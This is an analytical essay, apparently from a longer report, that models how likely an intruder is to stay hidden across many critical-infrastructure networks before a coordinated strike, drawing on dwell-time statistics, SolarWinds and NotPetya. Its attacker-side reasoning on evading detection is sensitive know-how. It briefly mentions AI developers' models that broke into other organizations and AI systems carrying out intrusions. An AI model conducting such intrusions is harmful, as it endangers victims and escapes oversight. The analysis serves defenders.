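Suppose defenders find seven intrusions, after 1, 3, 9, 14, 40, 120 and 400 days. The median is 14 days. Now suppose other intruders entered at the same time as these seven and stayed hidden for more than 400 days.

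| Intrusions never found | Published median | Median of all intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 6 | 14 days | 400 days |
| 8 | 14 days | None, because most are never found |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Some undiscovered intrusions certainly exist at any given time, since 34 percent of the victims in Mandiant's data learned of theirs from outsiders, and many of those intrusions would presumably have continued otherwise. Their median dwell time was 25 days, against 9 for intrusions that victims found themselves. The difference gives only a partial indication of what an organization's own staff miss, because outsiders also miss intrusions.

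Annual reports include only intrusions that have already been discovered. An intrusion that began in June 2025 and is discovered in 2027 is missing from the 2025 figures, while one that began the same month and lasted two days is included. If the number of intrusions is growing, each year's figures contain too many short ones, because long dwell times can come only from intruders who entered years earlier, when there were fewer of them.

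These omissions all make the published median too short, but the choice of clients can bias it in either direction. Unit 42 (2026) describes its cases as ones that had escalated until the victim's own security staff called for backup. Staff who catch an intruder within an hour and clean up don't need to call anyone, so the quickest discoveries are missing and the median comes out too long. A small water utility with no security staff may neither find its intruder nor hire a firm to look, and leaving out such cases makes the median too short. This second effect probably matters more for a strike that depends on many small utilities, but if the targets are large banks and telephone companies, published figures could understate how quickly defenders react.

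### Missing logs and long tails

Calculating dwell time requires a date of entry, which investigators usually get from logs. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so, as Mandiant points out, they cannot see how an intruder who entered nearly 400 days ago got in. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and sometimes for only 24 hours. Intruders also erase logs, as they did at the Polish wind and solar farms.

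If investigators date the entry from the earliest surviving trace, a stay of 400 days can appear as one of 90. If they leave out the cases they cannot date, they will lose long stays more often than short ones. Either way, the published figure is too short. The BRICKSTORM average may also be too low, because it comes from cases that investigators could still date. Christopher's survey has the same problem, since the detection time is unknown for 13 percent of its OT incidents. If all of those lasted more than a month, the share of incidents that did would be 30 percent instead of 17 percent.

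Even an accurate median would not show how many footholds survive the whole holding time, which is what the planner of a strike most needs to know. The OT survey shows how misleading the median can be, because 17 percent of the intrusions in it lasted more than a month. If the chance of discovery were the same every day and in every network, a median of one day would mean that half of the intrusions remained after a day, a quarter after two days, and about one in a billion after thirty.

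Defenders find some intrusions almost immediately and others only after a very long time, so no single detection rate can describe them all. The median mostly reflects the intrusions that are easy to detect. The survey can't show how long the slowest detections take, since 6 percent of 73 incidents is about four organizations.

An intruder who goes undetected for a long time may still have left evidence. Palo Alto Networks reports that in many of its cases the signs were in the logs all along, but scattered across systems that nobody had connected. A defender who starts looking properly could therefore find an old intrusion quickly. Where defenders do look, intruders with very long dwell times are less secure than the past figures suggest.

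### Testing defenders with planned intrusions

An unbiased measurement of how long intrusions go undetected has to include those that nobody has discovered. Someone other than the victim must know when each intrusion began, follow all of them, and count any that are still hidden as lasting at least as long as they have been followed. The start times can come from an attacker's own records or, in several recent cases, from the logs of AI developers whose models had broken into other organizations. They can also come from a red team, a group of specialists who break into an organization with its leaders' permission but without warning most of its defenders.

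CISA runs such tests and publishes some of the results. In early 2023, its red team entered the network of a federal civilian agency in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD, whose purposes include measuring how long a state-backed intruder could stay. The team took control of the agency's main network and reached a partner organization from there. The agency's defenders did not notice for about five months. During the exercise, the team reported the flaw it had first entered through to the few officials who knew about the test, and the agency repaired it. A thorough investigation of whether anyone had already used the flaw would have revealed the intrusion, but the agency did not conduct one.

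A year earlier, CISA had tested a large critical-infrastructure organization with several sites and what CISA considered mature defenses. The organization's staff never detected the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

In both tests the dwell time is a minimum, because the exercise ended before the defenders found anyone. The federal case is especially relevant to a synchronized strike, since the team did more than a waiting intruder would need to and still went unnoticed for months. But two organizations are too few to establish a detection rate, and CISA may prefer to publish the most instructive tests, which are likely to be those in which the defenders did badly. A fair estimate would need the results of every test, including those in which the defenders caught the team on the first day.

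### A range for a patient intruder

The median dwell time of 122 days for espionage is a reasonable low estimate, because it comes from actual intruders who wanted to stay hidden and most of the biases make it too short. A saboteur could be detected sooner than these spies, for example by making mistakes with unfamiliar industrial equipment, but a planner who needed months of secrecy would presumably choose people or tools at least as hard to detect.

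The upper end requires some assumptions because the BRICKSTORM figure of 393 days is an average, and a few very long cases can raise an average well above the median. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, the median would be 0.69 times the average, or about 272 days.

Both figures also need a correction for intrusions that nobody ever finds. If one espionage intrusion in three is never found, half of all intrusions equals three-quarters of those that defenders eventually find. With a constant daily chance of detection, finding three-quarters takes twice as long as finding half, so the median would rise from 122 to 244 days. If one BRICKSTORM intrusion in five is never found, its median would rise from 272 to about 385 days. These shares are guesses, chosen to show how sensitive the median is to undetected intrusions.

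A median dwell time of about 120 to 400 days is therefore defensible for a patient intruder. The median could be longer, and it doesn't exist if defenders never find half of such intrusions. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon kept access to some American networks for at least five years, but those are among the longest known cases, so they don't show how long a typical intrusion lasts.

The holding time of 180 days in the middle case falls inside this range. A single foothold would more likely than not be discovered before the strike if dwell times are at the lower end, or stay hidden if they are at the upper end.

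## How the chance of discovery grows with the number of networks

The plan requires every foothold to last until the strike. Even if each one has a 50% chance of lasting, the chance that all of them last shrinks with every network added.

### From one network to many

If a single network has a constant detection rate, the chance that defenders find a hidden intruder on a given day does not depend on how long the intruder has been there. If the median dwell time is *m* days, half of all intruders are still hidden after *m* days. Those intruders face the same odds over the next *m* days, so a quarter are hidden after 2*m* days and an eighth after 3*m*. The chance that an intruder is still hidden after *T* days is therefore 2^(−*T*/*m*).

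Now suppose the intruder holds *N* such networks for *T* days each. If a discovery in one network makes a discovery in another neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply. (Intrusions that share a tool or a supplier break this condition.) Multiplying 2^(−*T*/*m*) by itself *N* times gives

chance of no discovery = 2^(−*NT*/*m*).

In the four-network plan, the intruder enters on 1 March and strikes on 1 September, 184 days later. With the 122-day median for espionage, each foothold has a 35 percent chance of lasting that long. The chance that all four last is 0.35 to the fourth power, or about 1.5 percent.

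The formula also gives the median time to the first discovery, which is *m*/*N* days, because the chance of no discovery is one half when *NT*/*m* equals 1. With four networks that is 122/4 = 30.5 days, so the intruder has an even chance of being discovered by the end of March. The technician noticed the strange log-in on 10 May, which was fairly late, since the intruder had only about a 20 percent chance of staying undiscovered until then.

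By the same condition, an even chance of reaching the strike date undetected requires *m* to equal *NT*. This means the median dwell time in each network must be as long as all the holding times added together.

The number of networks and the holding time enter the formula only as their product, the network-days. Sixteen networks held for 180 days carry the same risk as 2,880 networks held for one day, or one network held for almost eight years. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) derives a formula of the same form for a single intruder working through successive layers of defense in one organization. The chance of getting through undetected falls exponentially with the product of the detection rate, the time each layer takes and the number of layers. The same mathematics also applies to networks, because in both cases the intruder has to survive a series of independent risks. Lohn uses a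 constant detection rate as the natural choice when there is no reason to think the intruder becomes easier or harder to detect over time.

### Sixteen networks for six months

If a source reports an average dwell time instead of a median, the formula becomes *e*^(−*NT*/average), where *e* is about 2.718. The table uses the formula that matches the statistic each source reports. Sixteen networks could be four targets in each of four sectors.

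| Networks | Days held | Dwell time in each network | Median time to first discovery | Chance of no discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 180 | Median of 122 days | 7.6 days | 8 in 100 million |
| 16 | 180 | Average of 393 days | 17 days | 0.07% |
| 16 | 180 | Average of five years | 79 days | 21% |
| 100 | 1 | Median of 122 days | 1.2 days | 57% |

The first row uses the espionage median, and the second uses the average for BRICKSTORM intrusions. The third uses Volt Typhoon's five years, one of the longest known stays, as the average. This is very generous to the attacker, who is still discovered about four times in five. The last row involves far more networks but only 100 network-days, and the attacker is more likely than not to remain undetected.

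The condition *m* = *NT* gives the median dwell time at which each of the three strike cases has an even chance of discovery. The low case, ten networks for 14 days, requires 140 days, which is within the range of 120 to 400 days that the evidence supports for a patient intruder. The middle case, 50 networks for 180 days, requires 9,000 days, or almost 25 years. The high case requires a thousand years.

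A figure such as 8 in 100 million should not be taken literally, because the assumed dwell time is far more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident in the 122-day median and gives a 10 percent chance to the five-year average. The overall chance that all sixteen footholds stay hidden is then about 2 percent, and almost all of it comes from the five-year case. The most that can be concluded from the formula is that all sixteen are very unlikely to stay hidden, unless patient intruders last much longer than the known cases suggest.

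The formula also gives only the chance of at least one discovery, not the number of footholds found. With a median dwell time of 122 days, each of the sixteen footholds has a 36 percent chance of lasting 180 days, so defenders would find about ten of them. With an average dwell time of five years, they would find one or two. Defenders would probably find something in either case, but the difference matters greatly if they are trying to recognize a plan. Adding networks does not by itself raise the expected share of footholds found, which depends on the holding time and the dwell time.

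### Entering one network after another

So far we have assumed that the attacker enters every network on the same day. An attacker with limited staff might instead enter one network a day, so the first foothold would have to remain in place until the attacker had entered all the others.

When an attacker enters the last of ten networks, they have held the first for nine days, the second for eight, and so on down to zero, for a total of 45 network-days. With a median dwell time of 122 days, the chance of reaching that point undetected is about 77 percent.

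For *N* networks the sum is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, which is close to half the square of *N*. A hundred networks therefore add up to 4,950 network-days, 110 times as many as ten, and the chance of staying unseen falls to about 0.6 in a trillion. The sum grows roughly with the square because a larger plan has more footholds to find and the early ones wait longer. At this pace the attacker has a roughly even chance of staying unseen with 16 networks. These figures count only the time up to the last entry, and each further day of waiting for the strike date adds *N* network-days.

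Total waiting time grows with the square of the number of networks only if the attacker enters them at a fixed pace. An attacker who can enter ten a day needs ten days to enter a hundred, which adds up to only 450 network-days of waiting and leaves an 8 percent chance of staying unseen. An attacker who could enter all hundred on one day would have no waiting time. If the preparation period has a fixed length and the attacker works faster to fit in more networks, waiting time grows in proportion to their number, as in the earlier estimate that steady entry halves the middle case to 4,500 network-days. The argument from gradual preparation therefore applies most strongly to attackers who are short of skilled labor.

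An attacker may also continue after a discovery. Part of Lohn's paper models a defender who repairs broken defenses while the attacker breaks new ones. Each broken defense gives the defender an ongoing chance to notice something, so the rate of discovery rises with the number broken. Eventually the defender repairs defenses as fast as the attacker breaks them, and the number of broken ones levels off.

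An attacker can accumulate many networks even while defenders are discovering some of them. If the daily chance of discovery is constant, a median dwell time of 122 days corresponds to an average of 176 days. An attacker who enters one new network a day and loses each one as soon as it is discovered would hold 50 after about 59 days, having lost nine. The number held would keep climbing toward 176. The chance of reaching 50 with no discoveries is only about one in a thousand, but losing nine networks delays the attacker by just nine days unless someone connects the discoveries.

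### One well-watched network

Some targets are better defended than others, so the chance of discovery differs between networks. The chance of no discovery overall is still the product of each network's chance of no discovery. If the networks' detection rates are constant, they add up to the overall detection rate.

Suppose fifteen of the sixteen networks have an average dwell time of five years and the last has a median of 14 days. The chance that the intrusions in all fifteen stay hidden for 180 days is about 23 percent. For the last network, the chance is 2^(−180/14), or about 1 in 7,400, so the chance that all sixteen intrusions stay hidden is about 3 in 100,000. That chance was 21 percent when all sixteen networks had the five-year average, so replacing one poorly watched network with a well-watched one makes discovery nearly certain.

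The well-watched network has about 90 times the detection rate of each of the others. It therefore accounts for 86 percent of the total rate, and the first discovery will probably happen there. The median time to first discovery is 12 days instead of 79.

Averaging the dwell times before applying the formula greatly overstates the chance of no discovery. The average across the sixteen networks is about 1,713 days, or 4.7 years, which gives a 19 percent chance, about 6,000 times too high. A few long dwell times raise the average but don't hide the intruder in the network where detection is quick. For the same reason, a large strike may still be hard to prepare in a sector where most companies take years to notice an intruder.

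This conclusion applies only if the strike needs the well-watched network. If the planner drops it, the strike loses one target and the chance of staying hidden goes back up to 23 percent. A region's only large bank or main grid control room would be hard to replace, but one of several thousand water utilities would not.

### If survivors become harder to find

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the detection rate is constant. An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network at first, but can later wait and do very little. Detection would therefore depend more on what the intruder does than on how many days pass, and an intruder who went undetected for the first weeks would become much harder to find.

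Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) allows a partial test because it gives the distribution of dwell times, as well as the 11-day median, for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024. The last column of the table shows the constant daily chance of discovery that would produce each share. For example, 45.1 percent of the intrusions were discovered within a week. A daily chance of 8.2 percent would produce that share, because it would leave 0.918⁷, or 54.9 percent, undiscovered after seven days.

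| Time since entry | Share discovered in this period | Implied chance per day |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 45.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 to 5 years | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| More than 5 years | 0.5% | Not calculable |

Across Mandiant's whole caseload, the discovery rate falls by a factor of about 26 between the first week of an intrusion and the second half of the first year. A constant rate with a median of 11 days to discovery would leave only one intrusion in 84,000 hidden after 180 days, but 13.4 percent of the cases lasted more than six months.

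The daily chance of discovery probably falls more steeply over time than these figures show, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has found. If there were ten undiscovered intrusions for every hundred discovered, the daily chance in the second half of the first year would halve, to about 0.16 percent. In the first week it would drop only from 8.2 to 7.3 percent.

This pattern could arise because each intruder becomes harder to find with time, or because each intrusion has its own constant rate of discovery and the easy ones leave the sample first. Smash-and-grab extortion in a monitored network is over within days, so the cases left after six months are mostly skilled spies in unmonitored networks. Mandiant's table can't distinguish the two explanations, but since the caseload mixes extortionists with spies, the second surely explains a good part of the decline. To the extent that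 it does, a patient intruder gains no safety from having survived the first month, and the formula for unequal networks remains correct.

If the first explanation is nevertheless right, we can represent it simply by replacing *T*/*m* with its square root, so that the chance of staying hidden in one network is 2^(−√(*T*/*m*)). Half of the intrusions still last at least 122 days, but a quarter last at least 488 days instead of 244. The chance that intrusions in sixteen networks all go unnoticed for 180 days is then about 1.4 in a million, which is 18 times higher than under the constant rate but still negligible.

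Switching to a falling rate hurts quick plans more than it helps slow ones. For 100 networks held for one day, the chance of no discovery drops from 57 percent to about 0.2 percent, because a falling rate with the same median must start higher. The 0.2 percent figure is unreliable, since the square root makes the rate rise without limit toward the moment of entry, but the direction of the change is right. If entry and exploration are the conspicuous part of an intrusion, an attacker who holds 100 networks for a day still has to go through that part 100 times.

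In the extreme case, which is even simpler to model, defenders find one intrusion in ten during the first weeks and never find the others. Waiting beyond those weeks adds no risk of discovery, so the attacker could wait years for the right moment. But the chance that all the footholds survive is 0.9 to the power *N*, which is 19 percent for 16 networks and 0.5 percent for 50. For an even chance with 50 networks, defenders would have to find only about 1.4 percent of the intrusions.

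The chance of staying undiscovered falls exponentially with the number of networks as long as the discoveries are independent, however detection varies over time. It falls exponentially with the holding time only if the rate of detection is constant, and the evidence for that is much weaker. An objection to the strike that relies on many networks is therefore better supported than one that relies on a long wait.

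More detailed models drop the fixed rate. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates an attacker and a defender who choose their moves against each other, with Volt Typhoon as the case study. The simple formula can't represent that contest, but it shows which assumption produces which result.

### Faster detection and wider coverage

If defenders halve the average dwell time in every network, they square the attacker's chance of staying hidden in all of them. An attacker in sixteen networks with an average dwell time of five years has a 21 percent chance of remaining undetected for 180 days. With an average of two and a half years, the chance is 4 percent. An improvement that seems modest to any one company can therefore be decisive against a plan that requires access to many.

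Mandiant's cases give some idea of the size of this effect. The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months fell from 32 percent in 2018 to 13.4 percent in 2024, a factor of 2.4. For sixteen independent networks, the chance that all of them stay hidden for six months falls by that factor to the sixteenth power, or about a million. Much of the decline may come from the growing share of quick extortion attacks, so a patient intruder's prospects have probably worsened by much less.

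If defenders cut the time to discovery in just one of the sixteen networks from an average of five years to a median of 122 days, the attacker's chance drops from 21 to 8 percent. Mandiant's advice for finding long-term intruders suits this purpose because it concerns the places where detection is slowest. Mandiant recommends monitoring network traffic around equipment that can't run ordinary security software, sending logs to central storage that keeps them longer, and searching for intruders routinely instead of waiting for an alert. It also recommends checking that important systems produce the records defenders expect.

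Whether defenders should make good detection faster or extend it to more networks depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose one network in ten has a median dwell time of 14 days, the rest have an average dwell time of five years, and the attacker picks sixteen networks without knowing which are closely monitored. The attacker has an 81 percent chance of picking at least one that is. The table shows the chance that the attacker goes undiscovered under this arrangement and under two ways of improving it.

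| Well-watched networks | Median dwell time there | Held for 180 days | Held for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14 days | 3.8% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 7 days | 3.8% | 25% |
| 2 in 10 | 14 days | 0.6% | 17% |

If the attacker needs six months to prepare, faster detection in the same networks barely reduces the attacker's chance of staying undetected until the strike, because defenders there would have found the intruder long before then. Covering twice as many networks cuts that chance to about a sixth. Faster detection starts to make a real difference when the attacker needs only two weeks, although wider coverage still helps more in this example.

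Defenders also have some influence over the holding time and the number of networks. Lohn points out that improving any one of the three factors helps more when the other two are already high, and recommends raising them together. Equipment and passwords that differ between sites slow the attacker down and lengthen the holding time. Backup power, and grids that can contain a local failure, force the attacker to enter more networks for the same effect. The extra network-days endanger the attacker only where the detection rate is well above zero, so these measures do little good if nobody is looking for intrusions.

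An attacker who can tell which networks are well monitored will avoid them where possible, so monitoring networks at random loses most of its value. The priority then is the networks that a strike can't do without. The low case has ten of them, and with a median dwell time of 122 days, the attacker has a 45 percent chance of reaching the strike date undetected. If the operators of those ten networks could find a patient intruder as quickly as Mandiant's clients find the typical one, with a median of 14 days, the chance would fall to 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

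## Intrusions that share a cause

The chance of 8 in 100 million that sixteen footholds all stay hidden for 180 days depends on the fourth premise, that discoveries are largely independent of one another. Intrusions that belong to one plan are unlikely to meet that condition, because they share planners and often a supplier, software flaw or tools. Such intrusions tend to stay hidden or come to light together, which improves the attacker's chance of going completely unnoticed. Once one is discovered, however, defenders elsewhere know what to look for, and the detection rate can rise in every network at once.

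### Why a shared factor matters so much

Suppose nobody knows how skilled the intruder is, but the same skill applies in every network. We can represent this by multiplying all the detection rates by a common factor *F*, which averages 1 over the intruders who might attempt the strike. An intruder with an *F* of 0.1 is detected at a tenth of the average rate in every network.

Let Λ be the expected number of discoveries when *F* is 1. For sixteen networks held for 180 days, with a median dwell time of 122 days, Λ = 16 × 180 × 0.693 / 122 = 16.4, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. (Λ can exceed the number of networks because it assumes that the intruder returns to each network immediately after a discovery.) For any given *F*, the chance of no discovery is *e*^(−*F*Λ). If *F* follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, and has variance θ, averaging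 over all its values gives

chance of no discovery = (1 + θΛ)^(−1/θ).

Statisticians call this a shared frailty model. *Laplacian-P-splines for shared Gamma frailty models applied to clustered right-censored time-to-event data* (2026) applies it to groups whose members share an unobserved risk. *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model Estimation and Simulation with frailtySurv* (2017) explains that a θ of zero means there is no shared factor. The formula then gives the same answer as assuming independence.

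| Variance of the shared factor (θ) | Chance of no discovery in sixteen networks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 17% |

With a θ of 1, the chance that defenders find none of the attacker's sixteen footholds is about 6 percent, more than 700,000 times higher than under independence. When discoveries are independent, good luck in one network tends to cancel bad luck in another, so defenders usually find about ten footholds, and more than nine times in ten they find between seven and thirteen. For them to find none, the attacker would have to escape discovery independently in all sixteen cases.

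When all sixteen intrusions depend on one factor that varies this widely, good and bad luck no longer average out across them. Defenders find almost nothing if the intruder is very skilled and almost everything if the intruder is clumsy. The seventeen possible numbers of discoveries, from zero to sixteen, are about equally likely, so the chance of no discoveries is about one in seventeen, or 6 percent.

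About four-fifths of that 6 percent comes from exceptional intruders, the roughly one in ten with an *F* below 0.1. An intruder of exactly average skill still has only an 8 in 100 million chance of going undetected. The 6 percent figure applies when an analyst doesn't know which intruder is attempting the strike.

A shared factor also weakens the effect of adding networks. With a θ of 1, going from 16 networks to 32 roughly halves the attacker's chance of going unnoticed, to 3 percent. Under independence, the same doubling would square a chance that is already tiny. In the middle case, with 50 networks held for 180 days, the attacker has a 1.9 percent chance of going unnoticed. In the high case, with 1,000 networks held for a year, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. The attacker will still probably be discovered, but the probability of discovery in the middle case is about 98 percent, whereas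 under independence it would be much closer to 100 percent.

These figures keep the average detection rate fixed. If we instead fix the median dwell time across all intruders at 122 days, the average rate must be somewhat higher, and the chance for sixteen networks falls from 6 percent to 4 percent.

The result doesn't depend on the gamma distribution. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which deals with two layers of encryption failing together, relates its measure of dependence to a simpler model that mixes complete independence with a completely shared outcome. Each foothold has a 36 percent chance of lasting 180 days. In that model, if there is a 16 percent chance that all sixteen share one outcome, the chance that they all survive is about 0.16 × 0.36, which is again about 6 percent.

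Insurers have a similar problem, because one software flaw can lead to claims from many customers. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes a 2005 model in which a single factor represents a vulnerability shared by a whole portfolio of risks. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites earlier research that found that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated, and adds that negative correlation is rare. This supports the direction of the correction, but it concerns whether firms suffer incidents together rather than discover intruders together.

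The size of the correction is much less certain, and a θ of 1 is only an illustration. The wide spread of dwell times in Mandiant's cases isn't enough to determine θ, because some of that spread comes from differences between victims, and θ includes only the part shared by an intruder's targets. To estimate θ, researchers would need discovery dates for many intrusions, grouped by campaign.

### SolarWinds: one supplier and months unseen

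In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service reached many organizations through one supplier, SolarWinds, which sells a widely used network management program called Orion. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, dates the first known breach of SolarWinds to January 2019. Customers could download altered Orion updates from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds told a Senate committee in *Questions for the Record* (2021) that its investigators lacked the data to rule out an earlier breach.

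Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers could have received an altered update. SolarWinds has pointed out that this figure is based on downloads and that some of those customers could not have been affected. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers. A US official told GAO that nine federal agencies were compromised.

Using a supplier concentrated much of the early risk of detection in one network. The intruders had to stay hidden at SolarWinds for more than fourteen months before the first altered update went out. At the median of 122 days for espionage intrusions, a single foothold has about an 8 percent chance of lasting that long, and a hundred separate footholds would have had practically no chance of all surviving.

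Defenders found signs of the campaign several times before they understood it. In early July 2020, according to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the security firm Volexity noticed suspicious activity on a client's computers and suspected a bad SolarWinds update. It dealt with the problem but didn't think it had enough evidence to alert SolarWinds or the government. About three months later, Palo Alto Networks found malicious software that seemed to come from SolarWinds' Orion software. It investigated with SolarWinds, but they could not identify the cause and closed the case. Someone at a federal telecommunications agency also apparently scanned the malicious file in August, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2021), but it is unclear whether the agency's staff did anything about it.

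The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, uncovered the campaign. In late November, its staff checked an alert that an employee had apparently registered a second phone, and learned that the employee had not. More than 100 people worked on the investigation and eventually traced the intrusion to Orion. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that the firm informed SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published signs of the intrusion that others could search for.

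The first known discovery came in July 2020, and the campaign was exposed in December. A strike on 1 September would have come after one or two sightings that nobody had connected. If the attackers had waited until 1 February 2021, every Orion customer would have had seven weeks to look for them.

A rough calculation shows how far the case departs from what independent detection at typical rates would produce. Suppose the intruders had entered 50 of their eventual victims by early July and had been inside each for an average of 50 days. At the espionage rate, those 2,500 network-days should have produced about 14 discoveries, but only one is publicly known. On these assumptions, the intruders were about fourteen times harder to find than typical spies, across all their victims at once. If θ is 1, about one intruder in fifteen would be that hard to find.

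The entry dates in this calculation are guesses, and other victims may have removed the intruders quietly, as Volexity did. The SolarWinds campaign is famous partly for its length, so it shows that such cases occur but not how often.

The campaign was for espionage, which limits what it shows about a strike. GAO judges that the intruders had enough access to carry out far more destructive operations. But stopping a water supply is harder than wiping office computers, because the intruders would have had to study each site's OT. They also pursued fewer than 1 in 180 of the customers who might have received the update. Pursuing a thousand customers would have given defenders at least ten times as many opportunities to notice something.

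### NotPetya: worldwide disruption with little local preparation

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through an update to M.E.Doc, tax accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Hackett (2017) reported that afternoon in *Everything to Know About The Latest Worldwide Ransomware Attack* that the program was already halting businesses. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to the international law of cyber operations, says 80 percent of the affected systems were in Ukraine. It also lists large companies affected elsewhere, including the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and FedEx.

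NotPetya caused damage across sectors. Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* gives an estimate of $10 billion worldwide and describes an American hospital system that lost its most important computers for about a week. In 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russians over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* puts the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion.

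*Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), published by the security firm ESET, identifies at least three altered updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers therefore had to keep their access to the supplier hidden for at least 74 days before the strike. At the espionage median, one foothold has about a 66 percent chance of lasting that long.

M.E.Doc's customers could have had an altered version of the software on their computers for up to ten weeks before the attack. But NotPetya also spread from Ukraine to dozens of unrelated companies, as The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes. Those companies probably had no intruder in their networks before that day, so even good detection would have found no preparations there.

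This is the clearest historical evidence against the first three premises. An attacker disrupted organizations in several sectors on one day without holding access to each one for months. As in Poland, multiplying the number of victims by the longest holding time would greatly overstate the exposure.

A shared supplier created one earlier opportunity to discover the operation. On 18 May, 40 days before NotPetya spread through the same supplier, different ransomware spread through an M.E.Doc update, mostly in Ukraine. ESET recalls that the event drew little attention, even though the firm released a tool for recovering the affected files.

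But NotPetya spread without control, so the attackers could not have known which foreign companies would stop working or for how long. CISA notes that Microsoft had released an update in March that fixed one of the flaws NotPetya used, so some of the damage depended on which companies had installed it. NotPetya also attacked Windows computers, which are far more uniform than OT. NotPetya shows that an attacker can cause very costly disruption in many places at once, but not that they can shut down a chosen set of essential services this way.

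### What other defenders learn from a discovery

After an intrusion is discovered, investigators can publish indicators of compromise, the traces it left on computers or networks. Other organizations can then search for the same traces. An organization that would not have noticed an intruder on its own may find one within hours of receiving a good list.

SolarWinds gives a rough idea of how much this can help. There were about four known sightings in the 260 days between the first altered updates and FireEye's announcement. Seventy-five days after the announcement, Mandia told Congress that the intruders had breached dozens of organizations, which learned of it only from law enforcement or a business partner. If "dozens" means at least 24, victims came to light about twenty times as fast after the announcement as before it. The true increase may have been smaller, since some victims probably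 noticed something earlier without reporting it.

Suppose defenders discover one of the sixteen footholds and publish indicators that make the other fifteen twenty times easier to find. The median dwell time for those fifteen would fall from 122 days to about 6. After a week, about seven would still be hidden, and after a month, probably none or one. Without the indicators, about thirteen would still be hidden after a month.

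How much a discovery helps depends on what the intrusions have in common.

| Common cause | What one discovery can tell other defenders |
|---|---|
| Altered product from one supplier | Which organizations to check, and for what |
| Flaw in a widely used product | Which systems to repair and search |
| Same tools, entered separately | What traces to search for, but not where |
| Same skilled operator, different tools | Very little, unless investigators recognize the operator |

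A shared supplier can let defenders act against every intrusion at once. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used a feature of the malicious Orion code to stop it from operating. This made the code much harder for the intruders to use anywhere, but it did not remove them from networks where they had already set up other ways in.

By January 2021, attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws in early March. According to GAO, about 400,000 customers were at risk worldwide. Patching blocked new intrusions through these flaws, but attackers already inside could keep their access, so defenders still had to search each server.

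Intrusions that share an operator can be harder to deal with than intrusions that share a product, as Volexity's experience shows. *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*, published by BloombergQuint, reports that the firm fought the same group at an American think tank for most of a year. Volexity removed the intruders more than once, but they came back in a different way, the last time through SolarWinds' Orion software. Volexity knew it was facing the same group each time, but this gave Orion's other customers no reason to check their software.

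Indicators help only if they reach people who can use them. Mandia said victims hesitate to share what they know because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity and a lower share price. Officials told GAO that secrecy rules slowed sharing and that agencies passed on information by hand when the process should have been automated. Even SolarWinds, whose product was the common cause of the intrusions, told the Senate in August 2021 that it had received very little information from the FBI.

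Missing logs make dwell times hard to measure and also make indicators less useful for finding past intrusions. Some federal agencies had kept no logs. They could look for an intruder who was still active, but might be unable to tell whether one had entered months earlier and moved elsewhere in the network.

### When sharing a cause helps the attacker

Whether a shared cause helps or hurts the attacker depends mainly on how many footholds the strike needs. The table compares two ways of holding sixteen networks for 180 days. In the first, the intrusions have nothing in common, so discovering one reveals nothing about the others. In the second, they share a cause, with θ = 1. The table's last column assumes that defenders link the first discovery to the other intrusions and remove them all before the strike.

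| Footholds needed on the day | No common cause | Common cause, never linked | Common cause, always linked in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 8 in 100 million | 6% | 6% |
| At least 8 | 18% | 52% | 6% |
| At least 4 | 88% | 76% | 6% |

An attacker who needs all sixteen footholds does far better if they share a cause, even if defenders would immediately link any discovery to the others. Losing even one network defeats this attacker's plan, so it doesn't matter how many others a discovery exposes. An attacker who needs only four does better with separate intrusions, because one discovery can't expose the rest and defenders are unlikely to find more than twelve by chance.

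In this example, a common cause helps an attacker who needs eight if the chance that defenders link the first discovery to the others in time is below about 74 percent, and hurts if it is higher. The known history of SolarWinds suggests that the chance can be well below that, because defenders did not connect the first sightings. But it surely depends on how long they have. Defenders connected the sightings after about five months, so a common cause was safer for an attacker who would strike in the summer of 2020 than for one who planned to wait until the following spring.

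The comparison leaves out the work of preparing sixteen unrelated intrusions. An attacker with limited staff might be unable to do it, or might take so long that they lose their early footholds. Such an attacker may choose a common supplier or flaw even though one discovery could expose every intrusion. The short interval between NotPetya's first altered update and the strike reduced that risk, but an attacker who has to study many different industrial sites can't easily move as fast.

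The greatest threat to defenders is a highly skilled operator who uses different tools and suppliers in each network. The operator's skill makes every intrusion hard to find, and finding one does little to help defenders find the others. The intrusions may still be linked outside the targets through rented servers, payments or, if an AI system carries them out, records held by its developer.

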